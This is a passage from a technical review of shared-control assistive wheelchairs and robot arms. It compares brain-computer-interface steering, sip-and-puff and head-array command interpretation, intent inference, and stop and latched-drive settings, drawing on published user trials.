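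A plausible reason for this is the filter's assumption that the user always wants to move smoothly forward. When the second volunteer tried to turn round in a corridor, the filter rejected many of the commands. A user whose wheelchair has passed the door they wanted needs to make the same manoeuvre. If P_env is zero for a command, neither repeating it nor producing a clearer brain signal helps.

The volunteers did not know how the filter worked, and the researchers switched it on and off between sessions without telling them, so a way of turning round that worked in one session could fail in the next. Vanacker and colleagues suggested a filter that adapts to the user's driving habits, or one that switches itself off when the user is driving well.

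Millán, Galán and colleagues used a real wheelchair in *Asynchronous Non-Invasive Brain-Actuated Control of an Intelligent Wheelchair*, and the user again gave two steering commands a second. Obstacle avoidance corrected the user's commands only when a collision threatened. Two participants drove down a 19-metre corridor with obstacles. Each run took 250 to 350 seconds, or 500 to 700 commands, and both participants reported fatigue.

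In a second test, three participants tried to reach particular targets, with 30 attempts each. They came within a metre of the target in 20%, 37% and 7% of attempts. Random commands never got that close, so the participants were steering. A participant who overshot by more than two metres could not go back, and the attempt counted as a failure.

Obstacle avoidance, not the decoder, caused some of the misses. When participants headed straight for two of the targets, it pushed the wheelchair off course, so they had to learn to approach along a curve that the software allowed.

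### Left and right commands over default forward motion

Because giving two commands a second for five minutes is hard work, Carlson and Millán (2013), in *Brain–Controlled Wheelchairs*, let the user give no commands for most of the drive. The user imagined one movement to turn left and another to turn right. When they imagined neither, the chair drove forward and avoided obstacles by itself.

Carlson and Millán's wheelchair kept a map of the six-by-six-metre area around it. Ten sonar sensors covered the nearest half metre, and two webcams covered the floor from there to three metres away. The planner treated occupied areas as if they pushed the chair away. The EEG software discarded uncertain samples and waited for evidence to build up before issuing a turn, which reduced accidental commands. Four healthy people drove the chair, and Carlson and Millán report that the experienced ones did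 about as well as they did with manual control.

Tonin and colleagues later tested the same kind of control with three tetraplegic men with spinal cord injuries. P1, aged 26, could not move below the neck and needed a ventilator. P2 and P3, aged 59 and 56, could lift their arms and move their fingers slightly.

P1, P2 and P3 trained for five, three and two months respectively by turning a steering wheel on a screen. In the first session, they turned it the right way within the time limit in 45%, 55% and 43% of trials. P1 improved to 95% by the last session. P2 did not improve and averaged 68% across training. P3 reached 98% in the seventh session. The researchers then updated his decoder, and the new one responded differently from the one he was used to. His accuracy fell sharply and had recovered only to 74% when training ended. Recalibrating a decoder can therefore cause new misreadings,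 even when the new decoder fits the recorded data better.

In the driving test, a command placed a virtual target one metre from the wheelchair, 45 degrees to the left or right of its heading. The target attracted the chair and obstacles repelled it. The top speed was 0.2 metres per second, and the chair slowed near obstacles. The user had no "stop" or "back" command.

If the decoder reads "left" as "right", the chair heads off 45 degrees the wrong way. One correct "left" roughly restores the old heading, and a second makes the turn the user wanted. These commands can be misread too, so the formula from the previous section applies: a user with accuracy p needs 1/(2p − 1) commands per correct result. Combining this with the accuracies and command times that Tonin and colleagues recorded in the last training session shows how different the three drivers were:

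- P1 needed 1.1 commands per correct result, or about 3.4 seconds.
- P2, with an accuracy of 66% and 4.9 to 8.7 seconds per command, needed 3.1 commands, or 21 seconds. At top speed the chair covers 4.2 metres in that time.
- P3 needed 2.1 commands, but each took only 0.7 to 2.3 seconds, so a correct result took about 3 seconds.

The test room was 15 metres by 7, so P2 could cross more than half its width before getting one turn right.

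The course had four waypoints. The drivers went through a narrow passage between beds and a room divider, turned round at the far end, came back through the passage and turned right towards a doorway. P1 drove the course ten times, P2 five times and P3 six times.

| | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waypoints reached when driving | 95.0% | 45.0% | 73.3% |
| Waypoints reached in simulation, with assistance | 97.5% | 52.5% | 67.5% |
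| Waypoints reached in simulation, without assistance | 82.5% | 22.5% | 32.5% |
| Driving time without a command from the user | 46.7% | 83.3% | 42.3% |

The 73.3% for P3 is the published average, although his four published waypoint rates average 71.7%.

Every participant reached the first waypoint in every attempt. The last waypoint, the doorway, required a precisely timed turn. P1 reached it in 80% of attempts, P3 in 20% and P2 never. P3 therefore counts as one of the two participants who completed the course, although he usually didn't reach the end.

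P3 also gave the most commands, averaging 18.9 per waypoint, compared with 10.6 for P1 and 5.0 for P2. Only 26% of P3's commands were left turns, whereas a good route needed 42%. Tonin and colleagues treat such an imbalance as a sign of a malfunctioning BCI, so many of his right turns were probably unintended. P2 had trouble giving commands often enough, managing about one every 19 seconds while the chair kept moving.

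Tonin and colleagues conclude that accuracy alone does not predict how well someone drives. P2 and P3 ended training with similar accuracies, but P3 had learned to produce more distinct brain signals and to give commands faster. That fits the estimates above, though we can't tell from two drivers which of these differences mattered.

### How much the assistance helped

Tonin and colleagues used a simulation to compare driving with and without assistance. Nobody drove the real wheelchair with assistance switched off, because repeating the course would have been too demanding for the participants and the clinic. The researchers rebuilt the room in software and replaced each driver with a program that issued left and right commands at that person's speed and accuracy. They ran the simulation ten times per driver with assistance and ten times without.

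On average, the simulated drivers reached 72.5% of waypoints with assistance and 45.8% without it. The benefit was smallest for P1, who had the most reliable commands, while P2 and P3 reached fewer than half as many waypoints without assistance. The "unassisted" chair still slowed down near obstacles, so this comparison measures only the effect of steering assistance.

The simulation matches the real averages fairly well but is less accurate for individual waypoints. In the simulation, P2 made the turn at the far end in 70% of runs, compared with 20% in the real trials, and P3 got back through the passage in 60% of runs, compared with 100%. The simulated driver's intended command was always left or right, never silence, and its driving style could not change when the assistance was removed. A real person might therefore have coped better without help than the simulated driver did.

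The navigation system could not have driven the course alone. In another 20 simulated runs, Tonin and colleagues sent it a random turn command every one to five seconds, and it could not reach all the waypoints.

The software alone was steering during the periods without commands, which are harder to interpret because the driver may have been content or may have been failing to get a command through. P2 gave no command 83.3% of the time and missed most of the waypoints, which suggests that he was often trying to turn and failing.

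The design reduces the number of commands users have to send, but sending no command also takes effort. While most users rest, the decoder's output drifts towards left or right, and after a while the chair turns. This is known as the zero-class problem. To go straight, the driver has to keep balancing the two imagined movements against each other, which Tonin and colleagues call a major limitation and a source of high workload.

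### Choosing a destination

Another way to reduce steering is to let the user choose a destination. *A Noninvasive Brain-Actuated Wheelchair Based on a P300 Neurophysiological Protocol* (Iturrate, Antelis and colleagues, 2009) describes a wheelchair that shows the user a live reconstruction of the surroundings on a screen. The user selects a destination by P300, and the chair drives there by itself.

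The user selects points on a grid around the chair, such as "close left" or "far right", so a longer trip takes several selections. A 40-metre route took nine decisions and 11 minutes. The user has to confirm each selection by attending to a validation option, and on arrival the chair stops and waits for the next choice. Carlson and Millán point out that on trips to specific destinations, this wheelchair spent more time standing still than moving.

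Because the chair stands still during selection, the user, unlike P2, doesn't have to correct a mistake by the P300 classifier while the chair is moving. If the user notices the wrong spot on the screen and does not validate it, the chair stays where it is and the user makes one more selection. If a wrong spot is validated, the chair drives there and stops, and the user needs at least one new selection and validation to get back on course.

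Other wheelchairs let the user choose a destination. *Towards BCI-actuated smart wheelchair system* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier one, built by Rebsamen and colleagues, in which the user selects a stored location, such as the bed or the television, and can stop the chair on the way with a separate signal. One selection can be enough for a trip, but if it is wrong and the user doesn't stop the chair, the chair goes all the way to the wrong place. The list of locations also has to be updated when the furniture moves, and it can't include a person walking about.

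Tang and colleagues used a camera to find possible destinations. Their software recognised ten kinds of object, including doors, desks, people and bottles, and the user picked one using the P300 brain response. A red box showed which object the classifier had chosen, and the user clenched their jaw to accept it. A robotic arm on the chair could then pick up a bottle or press a switch.

Seven people tested the system ten times each and completed every test. The three patients needed an average of 2.04 selection rounds, or 7.4 seconds, to get the object they wanted. The four healthy participants needed 1.68 rounds, or 6.0 seconds. Each wrong round added 3.6 seconds, during which the wheelchair stood still. No participant accepted anything by accident, even while talking or drinking. However, the patients were not the people who most need a BCI. One had normal physical function, one had full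 use of his arms, and the third had difficulty walking.

In this design, the wheelchair can get the goal wrong even when the user selects the right object, because the software also guesses what the user wants the object for. If the user picks a chair, the software assumes they want to talk to someone sitting there and stops the wheelchair 80 centimetres away. If they pick an open door, it drives the wheelchair through. A user who only wanted to look into the next room would have to reverse out.

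The system had a second mode with six direct commands, such as "backwards" and "turn left". The patients' test route needed seven commands, including three direct ones to reverse from the desk and turn twice. For each direct command, the patient had to choose the mode, select the command, accept it and clench again to stop. Undoing a wrong destination would therefore take longer than choosing it.

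### Rejecting commands that the surroundings rule out

In the last group of designs, the user again gives directions such as "left" and "right", but each command takes the wheelchair to the next place where the user has a choice. Lopes and colleagues built an early version. According to Tang and colleagues, the user chose from five commands (forward, or a turn of 45 or 90 degrees to either side), and the software inferred the most likely destination from the command and a stored set of goals.

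Cruz (2020), in *Mental state monitoring for improving the Brain-Computer Interface robustness*, tested a later shared-control design. The map contained decision points, such as junctions, where the chair could go more than one way. The chair drove itself between these points and slowed down as it approached one. The user selected one of seven flashing symbols through a P300 BCI. The software ignored impossible commands, such as "left" when the chair could only go forward. Otherwise, it drove the chair to the nearest stored goal in the direction the BCI returned.

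The BCI ran continuously, each selection round took about seven seconds, and the system had to detect when the user did not want to give a command. Cruz tuned it for each person to keep unwanted commands rare, even if that meant missing some real ones, because an unwanted "back" could be complicated to undo, while the user could usually repeat a missed command before the slowed-down chair passed the decision point.

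Seven able-bodied people and six with severe motor disabilities drove a brain-controlled wheelchair from an office to a laboratory, through three narrow doorways and past four obstacles. The trip took about 11 minutes and needed at least five commands. The able-bodied drivers gave 10.3 on average and the disabled drivers 15.3. Some of the extra commands were needed to restart the wheelchair after it wrongly detected a dead end and stopped.

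Cruz reports that the BCI was right in 97.1% of rounds for the able-bodied group and 94.7% for the disabled group, and that the software's check raised these figures to 100% and 99.6%. All four figures are raised by the many rounds in which the user intended no command and the BCI correctly issued none. The figures after the check also count only wrong commands that reached the wheels as errors, so they exclude missed commands.

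In the individual results for this trip, the six disabled drivers had 17 wrong or unwanted commands, and the software blocked all but two. The BCI also missed 12 commands. A feasibility check can't restore those, so the drivers had to try again. Misses and wrong selections totaled 14, against 92 control commands, so about 15% of attempts to give a command failed.

The two commands that got through show that this approach has the same limit as the context filter. The software can reject a turn into a wall, but if both doors are open and the BCI returns the wrong one, the check cannot detect the error. The chair then drives to the next goal on the wrong side, and the user needs at least one more round to turn it back, plus the time to drive there and back.

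The BCI's ability to recognise when the user was not giving a command made the biggest difference to the user's workload. The able-bodied group drove the same route again with a version that lacked this ability and required a choice in every round. They needed 73 commands instead of 10, and an average of four wrong commands per trip reached the wheels. They also rated the mental demand 20 points higher on a 100-point scale. The disabled participants did not test this version, partly because their time was limited and partly because Cruz considered it unsuitable for them after seeing the first group's results.

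Cruz also tried having the BCI stop flashing the symbols once its confidence was high enough. On a shorter route, this saved about a second per command, but accuracy fell to 94.5% for the able-bodied group and 92.7% for the disabled group. One disabled driver gave 36 commands on a route that needed five, and the BCI was correct in only 82% of her rounds.

Calibrating this system took about two minutes, compared with months of training in Tonin and colleagues' trial. But the user had to look at a screen 30 centimetres away. All six disabled participants could already drive with a joystick, so the results may not apply to people who can't.

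### What one error costs in each design

The table compares the designs. The consequences of an error follow from each design's rules and were not measured. The routes differed, so the command counts are comparable only by order of magnitude.

| Design | Commands per trip | Cost of one error | Decisions left to the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanacker and colleagues: steering filtered by context | Up to about 330 in simulation | A swing of about 11 degrees, but the filter may block a turn back | Which steering commands are plausible; avoiding obstacles |
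| Millán and colleagues: steering with obstacle avoidance | 500–700 for a 19-metre corridor | A brief swing, or a missed turn if several errors coincide | Avoiding obstacles |
| Tonin and colleagues: left and right over forward motion | 5–19 per waypoint | Two correct commands while the chair moves | Speed, the path round obstacles, and going forward when the user is silent |
| Iturrate and colleagues: choosing a nearby spot | 9 decisions for 40 metres | One selection if the user catches it, otherwise a short drive and a new choice | The whole path to the spot |
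| Tang and colleagues: choosing an object | 7 on the test route | 3.6 seconds if the user catches it, otherwise several direct commands | The path, and what the user wants the object for |
| Cruz: directions with a feasibility check | 10 for able-bodied drivers, 15 for disabled drivers | Nothing if the manoeuvre is impossible, otherwise at least one seven-second round and the drive back | The path between decision points, and which commands to reject |

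In general, the fewer commands a trip takes, the further the chair takes the user after an undetected error. Confirming each choice before the chair moves avoids this, but adds a few seconds even when the choice is correct. That delay would probably be worthwhile for someone with P2's accuracy and speed, but for someone like P1, who reached 95% of waypoints by steering, confirmation would mostly slow the trip.

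These tests are now four to nineteen years old, but Zhou, Menassa and Kamat (2025) write in *Feasibility of Embodied Dynamics Based Bayesian Learning for Continuous Pursuit Motion Control* that most EEG wheelchairs still take discrete commands, such as "turn left" or a choice from a list of destinations. They want users to be able to adjust speed and direction continuously, partly because people change their minds on the way, for instance when they meet someone in a hospital corridor. Using 16 hours of recordings from four people following a target on a screen, they cut the error in decoded velocity by 72% compared with two common methods.

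Nobody drove a wheelchair in that study. If the method worked in a moving chair, users could gradually steer out of a wrong turn, as people with implants already can, and would depend less on the software guessing their goal correctly.

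## Interpreting sip-and-puff and head-array commands before the wheelchair acts

Sip-and-puff tubes and head arrays have a cleaner signal than an EEG cap, and most of their errors are slips by the user. But they limit what one command can express. A "left" command on a head array doesn't specify how sharply the wheelchair should turn or which of two doors on the left the user wants.

Software between the switch and the motors can make up for some of this. It can fit a command to a safe path, infer which command the user meant to give, or make the next command reveal more about the goal.

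### Blending a command with a safe path

Linear blending is the weighted average of the user's and the planner's commands that Jain and Argall used for their robot arm. Their planner's weight, α, depended on confidence in the goal. Ezeh, Trautman and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing shared control approaches for alternative interfaces*, made it depend on obstacles instead:

α = e^(−C × clearance)

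Clearance is the distance to the nearest obstacle along the path, scaled from 0 to 1. C is a constant that the researchers tuned by trial. If C were 5, the planner's weight would be 8% at a clearance of 0.5 and 61% at 0.1.

An average of two safe velocities is not always safe. If the user steers left round a pillar and the planner steers right, the average heads for the pillar. Probabilistic blending avoids this by choosing only among velocities that the planner has already checked for collisions. The planner scores each one for heading, clearance and speed. The software then considers pairs of velocities, one that the user might have meant (u_h) and one that the planner could carry out (u_R), and finds the pair with the highest value of

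agreement(u_h, u_R) × p(u_h given the command) × p(u_R)

It sends u_R to the motors. The agreement term is exp[−(u_h − u_R)²/2γ], so it shrinks as the two velocities move apart. The middle term is a bell curve centred on the command, with a spread of σ. Maximising over u_h first leaves a simpler expression:

p(u_R) × exp[−(u_R − command)²/2(γ + σ²)]

The sum γ + σ² therefore determines how far the wheelchair may depart from the command to follow a better path. Ezeh and colleagues made σ larger for sip-and-puff than for the head array, because sip-and-puff is harder to use, and set it to zero for the joystick.

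In this invented example, the user commands a turn of 30 degrees per second, and the planner considers two candidates. Turning at 25 degrees per second passes close to a door frame and scores 0.4, while turning at 10 degrees per second leaves more room and scores 0.8. If γ + σ² is 100, the products are 0.35 and 0.11, so the wheelchair turns at 25 degrees per second. If γ + σ² is 400, the products are 0.39 and 0.49, so the wheelchair turns at 10 degrees per second.

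The spread made the wheelchair turn when people clearly wanted to go straight, so Ezeh and colleagues took "forward" and "reverse" exactly as given and applied the spread only to turns.

In both kinds of blending, the planner's goal is always a point one metre away in the direction of the latest command, not an inferred destination. If a user at the junction means to sip softly for "left" but puffs softly instead, that point moves to the right, and the planner helps the wheelchair turn right without hitting anything.

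### Collisions in a simulator

Ezeh and colleagues recruited 13 able-bodied people aged 23 to 30, who sat in a stationary wheelchair and drove a simulated one. The course had a corridor with several tight spots, an open area and a narrow doorway. Each person drove it once with every combination of interface and assistance, after up to ten minutes of practice with each. Only ten could finish with sip-and-puff, so the analysis excludes the other three. The table gives the ten participants' average number of collisions, with the variation after the ± sign.

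| Interface | No assistance | Probabilistic blending | Linear blending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sip-and-puff | 29.0 ± 22.5 | 5.4 ± 3.5 | 9.4 ± 14.1 |
| Head array | 8.6 ± 8.1 | 2.2 ± 1.3 | 1.3 ± 0.7 |

Both kinds of blending significantly reduced collisions on both interfaces, but the experiment gives much less reason to prefer one over the other. Probabilistic blending averaged fewer collisions with sip-and-puff, but the large variation under linear blending suggests that a few drivers with many collisions raised linear blending's average. Ezeh and colleagues describe the two methods' performance as similar.

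The probabilistic method's safety depends on the planner. The planner's map used grid squares about as large as the clearance the wheelchair needed in the tight spots, so some velocities that passed the check were unsafe and caused the method's remaining collisions.

Assistance made driving safer but not faster. Neither method significantly changed the time or distance with sip-and-puff. With the head array, linear blending shortened the average route from 71.9 to 65.3 metres. Participants' workload ratings did not change significantly with either method.

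They rated probabilistic blending as more useful than no assistance for sip-and-puff, but generally preferred linear blending for the head array. Ezeh and colleagues suggest that linear blending was easier to learn because it restricted movement less. That seems a reasonable basis for choosing between them, because someone who can command turns reliably has less to gain from a planner that overrides those commands.

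The three people who could not finish with sip-and-puff are probably closer to the users who most need help than the ten who could.

### Inferring the breath the user meant

To correct a soft puff that should have been a soft sip, the software has to question the command itself. In *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots*, Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall model the steps between what a person wants and what the tube measures. The person wants an action, such as turning left, picks a breath for it, and produces a breath that may differ from the one they picked. The software works backwards from the measured breath with a Bayesian update:

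p(action given measured breath) ∝ p(action) × Σ p(measured breath given intended breath) × p(intended breath given action)

The sum runs over the four breaths the person may have intended. The last term accounts for people sometimes forgetting which breath does what. The researchers estimated it for each person by showing them an action and asking for the matching breath. The middle term accounts for physical slips, which they estimated by asking for a particular breath, such as a soft puff, and recording the breath the person produced. The remaining term, p(action), is how likely the person is to want each action at that moment.

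The software intervenes only if the breath it infers differs from the one it measured and its uncertainty is low. It then either blocks the measured command or replaces it with the inferred one.

Slips are common with sip-and-puff because breath pressure is hard to regulate. The preprint of *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots* also lists fatigue, stress and saliva in the straw as causes. But some of the difficulty comes from the command scheme. When the researchers restricted a joystick and a head array to the same scheme in a pilot test, people performed about as well as they did with sip-and-puff, and worse than with the normal controls for those devices.

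Ten people tested the assistance by using sip-and-puff to move a simulated robot along a set path on a screen. The robot had three modes, two for moving in different directions and one for rotating, and only one was available at a time. Two of the four breath commands moved the robot, and the other two switched modes. Each person did 12 trials with blocking, 12 with correction and 12 without help, each limited to 50 seconds.

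Correction gave the shortest times and the lowest workload, and people finished significantly more trials with it. Blocking gave the longest times, even longer than no help. Without help, someone who switched modes in the wrong direction could still reach the right mode by switching again, since there were only three modes. Blocking stopped every wrong switch, so the person was stuck until they worked out the right breath command. Even so, participants rated blocking as easier than working without help.

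These results depend on a fixed path, which gave the software the best next action at every point. A wheelchair's software has to guess that action, so its corrections can be only as good as the guess.

### When a deliberate command looks like a slip

An unusual but deliberate command can look just like a slip. In an invented example, a wheelchair is approaching the left door. Based on past trips, the software gives a 95% probability that the user wants to turn left, which is signaled by a soft sip, and a 5% probability that they want to stop, which is signaled by a hard sip. This user's soft sips come out hard 20% of the time, and their hard sips come out correctly 90% of the time.

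When the tube measures a hard sip, the wheelchair multiplies each command's prior probability by the probability of a hard sip given that command. This gives 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19 for "left" and 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 for "stop", so "left" has a probability of 81% after normalization. If that is enough to trigger a correction, the wheelchair turns left, even though the user may have meant "stop" because they saw a child in the doorway.

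Repeating the command may not help, because the model in *Customized Handling* treats each command separately. A second hard sip in the same situation would lead to the same correction. If the software carried its probabilities over from one sip to the next, the probability of "stop" would reach 52% after the second sip and 83% after the third, provided the slips were independent.

The preprint suggests that correction would suit situations where efficiency matters most, such as crossing a street in a powered wheelchair. A wrong correction would also do the most harm there. A safer design would never reinterpret the breath for "stop". The user would then sometimes stop by accident, which usually delays them by a few seconds, but a stop command changed to a left turn could cause a crash.

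The simulated robot stayed where it was when the software blocked a command, but a wheelchair with latched forward motion keeps going. If the software blocks an unusual but deliberate "left", the user may pass the door they were aiming for before they can try again.

### Tests with people who have spinal cord injuries

Nejati Javaremi, Loke and Argall then built a version that works without information about the user's path. In *Interface-Aware Assistance for 7-DoF Robot Arm Teleoperation*, the software predicts where each command would move a robot arm. If the robot's hand would hit a known object, the software treats the command as unintended. Otherwise, the command goes through unchanged.

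The software then rules out the unsafe action and assigns equal probabilities to the others. It raises the probability of the previous action if the user gave the last command only a moment ago or if that command moved the arm, and lowers it after a long gap. It then selects the most likely action and uses the person's record of slips to infer the intended breath. If its uncertainty is at or below a threshold, it replaces the command; otherwise, it blocks the command.

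The uncertainty threshold was lenient, at 0.9 on a scale where 1 means all actions are equally likely. With four possible actions, uncertainty is just under 0.9 when one action has a probability of 50% and the other three share the rest equally. The software could therefore replace a command with an action that had only a 50% chance of being right.

Two people with spinal cord injuries in the neck tested the system. One was a 40-year-old woman who had driven a powered wheelchair with a joystick for 20 years. The other was a 58-year-old man who did not use a powered wheelchair but enjoyed video games. Each used a sip-and-puff device to move a robot arm to take a cup from a shelf and put it down in a confined space on a table. They did this twice with assistance and twice without.

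| | Woman, no assistance | Woman, assistance | Man, no assistance | Man, assistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Collisions in each attempt | 0 and 2 | 0 and 0 | 5 and 6 | 0 and 0 |
| Mode switches in each attempt | 34 and 49 | 33 and 61 | 135 and 126 | 171 and 206 |
| Time in each attempt (seconds) | 119 and 167 | 124 and 149 | 455 and 528 | 350 and 351 |

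Collisions fell from 13 to none, but the software checked every command for collisions, so a system that simply refused unsafe commands might have prevented most of them without inferring which breaths the man intended. His time fell by 29% on average, which is better evidence of correction. Nejati Javaremi and colleagues attribute this to automatic mode switches. However, his mode switches rose by 44%, and the researchers could not tell whether the extra ones were useful corrections or wrong guesses.

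Both participants felt that the robot obstructed them and were sometimes confused about what it was doing. The researchers attribute this to cautious safety rules and suggest that the robot should signal what it is about to do. *Task-agnostic and interface-aware handling of unintended interface operation for robot arm teleoperation*, a paper on the same line of work, appeared in the *International Journal of Robotics Research* in October 2025.

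Loke and Argall infer the intended command more directly. They trained a recurrent neural network, which suits signals that change over time, to recognise the command from the sip-and-puff signal. The network needs no information about the robot, the surroundings or the user's goal. People with spinal cord injuries tested it in two forms of assistance for a robot arm. It reduced collisions, and they found the arm easier and more intuitive to operate with it.

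This approach should cope better with unusual intentions. If the network's only input is the breath, it has no basis for treating a clear hard sip as a mistake just because the user rarely stops there. But it probably can't help someone who gives a clear soft puff because they have forgotten that a soft puff means "right".

### From robot arms to wheelchairs

The participants with spinal cord injuries operated robot arms, and the ten in the earlier test moved a point on a screen, so none of them drove a wheelchair. Argall's *Interface-Aware Intelligence for Robot Teleoperation and Autonomy* includes shared-control wheelchairs with head arrays and sip-and-puff among the intended applications, so it matters which results would carry over to wheelchairs.

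The record of a person's slips should carry over best, because it describes the person and the tube. It may still need regular updates. The woman in the two-person test became confused while the researchers were collecting her data, which made her record unreliable. A record made while the person sits still may also be wrong when they are tired or driving over bumpy pavement.

The savings in mode switches would mostly disappear on a sip-and-puff wheelchair, which has a separate breath command for each direction, whereas the arm had seven things to control one at a time. The researchers chose the simulated task for the ten-person test because it needed more mode switches than a wheelchair does. Users of a three-pad head array still have to switch between forward and reverse, and automatic correction could help there.

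The collision check would catch mistaken commands that steer the wheelchair into walls or furniture but, like the feasibility checks in brain-controlled wheelchairs, it would miss one that leads safely through the wrong door. It can also interfere with deliberate contact, since the software would classify a command to push a door open with the footrest as unintended.

A related problem affects robots that learn from their users. A sip-and-puff user can move a robot arm sideways and then forwards, but not diagonally. Barsoum, Nejati Javaremi and colleagues (2026), in *Interface-Aware Trajectory Reconstruction of Limited Demonstrations for Robot Learning*, assume that the interface forced this sequence, so their software merges the two movements into a diagonal one. It keeps the movements separate if a joystick user makes them, because that person could have moved diagonally, and it leaves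 movements near obstacles unchanged.

The robots completed tasks faster after learning from the merged movements. But the software can't yet detect when a sip-and-puff user wanted the two-step route. A wheelchair that learned this way might cut across an open room when its user prefers to follow the wall.

### Choosing the command that reveals most

A correctly understood command can still fit several goals. To find the control mode in which the next command will reveal most, the software in *Active Intent Disambiguation for Shared Control Robots* simulates a short movement and a longer one in each direction the robot arm can move, and predicts how the belief would change. It then calculates four features:

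- the probability of the likeliest goal after the short movement
- the sum of the differences between the probabilities of all pairs of goals
- the gap between the two likeliest goals
- how differently the goals' probabilities change per unit of distance between the short and the longer movement

The software multiplies the first three, then averages the product with the fourth. It adds up the results for each control mode and selects the mode with the highest total.

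In the corridor with a door on each side, suppose each door has a 50% probability of being the user's goal. Driving forward a short way leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the gap between them is zero and so is the product. If a left turn would change them to 80% and 20%, the most likely goal has a probability of 0.8 and the difference between the two goals is 0.6. With only two goals, this difference is both the sum over pairs and the gap, so the product is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.29. Turning left therefore reveals more about the user's goal than driving forward.

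Gopinath and Argall tested the method with eight people, who used a robot arm to reach for objects and to pour from a cup. Each person used a joystick with five control modes and a head array with seven. At least once per trial, they had to press a button to request the mode that would reveal the most about their goal. With the head array, they pressed significantly fewer buttons than when they did all the mode switching themselves. With the joystick, the extra presses for requests offset the presses saved on switching.

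Neither interface became significantly faster. The planner's average weight rose only from 0.25 to 0.27, also not a significant change, so there is little evidence that knowing the goal earlier led to much more help. Joystick users made most of their requests early in a trial, but head-array users kept making them, probably because each command gave the software so little information.

The arm's thresholds for assistance would be risky in a wheelchair. With five possible objects, the planner began to contribute when the estimated probability of one object rose above 24%, and reached its maximum weight of 70% at 28%. It could therefore have its maximum weight in moving the arm towards one object when there was an estimated 72% probability that the user wanted a different one. A wheelchair at a row of five doors would need a much higher threshold.

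The method also works only for goals on its list, and the mode that reveals most about the user's goal may not be the one the user needs next. A wheelchair has few modes to choose from, but its designers could use the same scores to decide where it slows down for a command. At the start of a corridor, "left" could mean any door on the left, but it is much stronger evidence for a particular door when the wheelchair is level with it.

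### Moving while the goal is still uncertain

Waiting for the user to specify a destination wastes time if every likely route begins in the same direction. Sinyukov and Padır, in *A novel shared position control method for robot navigation*, let the wheelchair set off while the user is still choosing. Their screen shows a map divided into four coloured regions, one for each command. Every three seconds, the user selects the colour that covers their destination. The software updates the probability that each point on the map is the destination, redraws the regions so that each is about equally likely to contain it, and sends the wheelchair towards a new intermediate point.

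In principle, the best intermediate point A is the one with the lowest expected distance to the destination:

expected distance from A = Σ (distance from A to B) × (probability that B is the destination)

The sum runs over all points B on the map, and A has to be close enough to reach before the next command. In a corridor that leads to both doors, this rule drives the wheelchair forward, which is useful whichever door the user wants. The rule is less sensible once the wheelchair is between the two doors. Each metre it moves towards one door then takes it a metre further from the other, so the expected distance is lowest at whichever door is more likely, even if its probability is only 51%.

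The real wheelchair used a simpler rule that was faster to compute: it headed for the accessible point nearest the probability-weighted average of the possible destinations. If two doors were ten metres apart, with probabilities of 51% and 49%, that point would be ten centimetres from the middle. The wheelchair would not head for either door until the user's commands favoured one more strongly.

Mistakes are also fairly easy to reverse. At half a metre per second, the wheelchair travels at most 1.5 metres before the next selection. A misread command lowers the probability of the true destination but doesn't rule it out.

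In simulation, moving early generally took less time than waiting until the software had identified the goal. That test covered three routes, and the simulated user always intended the right colour. Sinyukov and Padır also recorded more than 250 trips with a real wheelchair, but the only driver was one of its designers. The driver used a keyboard, and the software added errors to imitate a less reliable interface.

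When the interface was 70% accurate, the software took two to four times as long to identify the destination as it did at 94%. The information-rate formula gives a similar result. A choice among four regions conveys 1.58 bits at 94% accuracy and 0.64 bits at 70%. The test area measured 27 by 17 metres and the map used ten-centimetre squares, so picking out one square takes up to 15.5 bits, or about 10 selections (30 seconds) at 94% accuracy and 24 selections (72 seconds) at 70%.

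The wheelchair covers 15 metres in 30 seconds and 36 metres in 72 seconds. At 70% accuracy, it would usually get close to the destination before the software had identified it. In the tests it did, and then moved around near the goal for between 20 and 100 seconds. On short trips, setting off early caused unnecessary movement. Sinyukov and Padır suggest that the wheelchair could wait to set off until the destination is likely to be far away, although this would no longer give the shortest expected time.

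Giving popular places a higher starting probability halved the time needed to identify the destination, and the driver found this much easier. But two of the longer trips took more time overall because many of the popular places were in one corner of the map. The wheelchair first turned towards that corner and changed course only after a couple of selections.

This would delay someone more if they wanted to go somewhere unusual. If the starting probability of a place is a tenth of what it would be without the popular places, the user must supply another 3.3 bits. At 70% accuracy, that takes about five more selections, or 15 seconds, during which the wheelchair may be heading somewhere more popular.

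The method does not need a fixed list of destinations, but it does need a map and a display that the user can watch while moving. Finding the right colour was very difficult because the destination could be a tiny spot near the border between two regions. Zooming in and smoothing the probabilities made the early choices easier, but in most runs the destination took longer to identify with smoothing. Sinyukov and Padır write that choosing a destination sometimes felt natural and sometimes like a fight. A driver who had not designed the system would probably find it harder.

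## Stop, confirm and cancel commands

Software that checks or reinterprets commands will not catch every mistake, so users also need ways to stop the chair, back out of a wrong turn or reject a choice before the chair acts on it. On commercial sip-and-puff and head-array wheelchairs, a clinician or dealer sets these up with switches and menu settings. On brain-controlled wheelchairs, researchers have mostly had to build them from the same slow brain signals that caused the mistake.

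### Momentary and latched driving

In momentary driving, the chair moves only while the user keeps giving the command, so a head-array user who presses the right-hand pad by accident can end the turn by moving their head away. In latched driving, a command stays in force until the user gives another one or a stop command. Latching is common for the forward direction in sip-and-puff, according to Quantum Rehab's *Digital/Switched Drive Control Options* (2022). It helps people who lack the strength to hold a switch down, which the same guide lists as a factor to consider before choosing switched control.

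The drawback of latching is that the chair keeps driving when the driver gives no command. If the breath tube slips out of the driver's mouth, the driver can't give the hard sip that stops the chair. A timeout limits how far the chair can then travel. Sunrise Medical's manual *R-Net Control System w/Omni2* describes a setting for how long a latched chair keeps driving after a command. At half a metre per second, a ten-second timeout lets the chair travel up to five metres after the last command. If each hard puff restarts the timer, a 40-metre corridor takes eight puffs instead of one.

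The stop command can fail too. To set up the tube, the user makes a series of soft sips and a series of hard ones, and Sunrise Medical recommends setting the threshold halfway between the hardest soft sip and the softest hard one. A tired user's hard sip may fall below that threshold, making the chair turn left instead of stopping. Quantum Rehab describes an alternative that depends less on pressure, in which a double puff means forward, a single puff means right and a double sip means reverse. Users have to get the timing right, since two puffs too far apart would probably count as two right turns.

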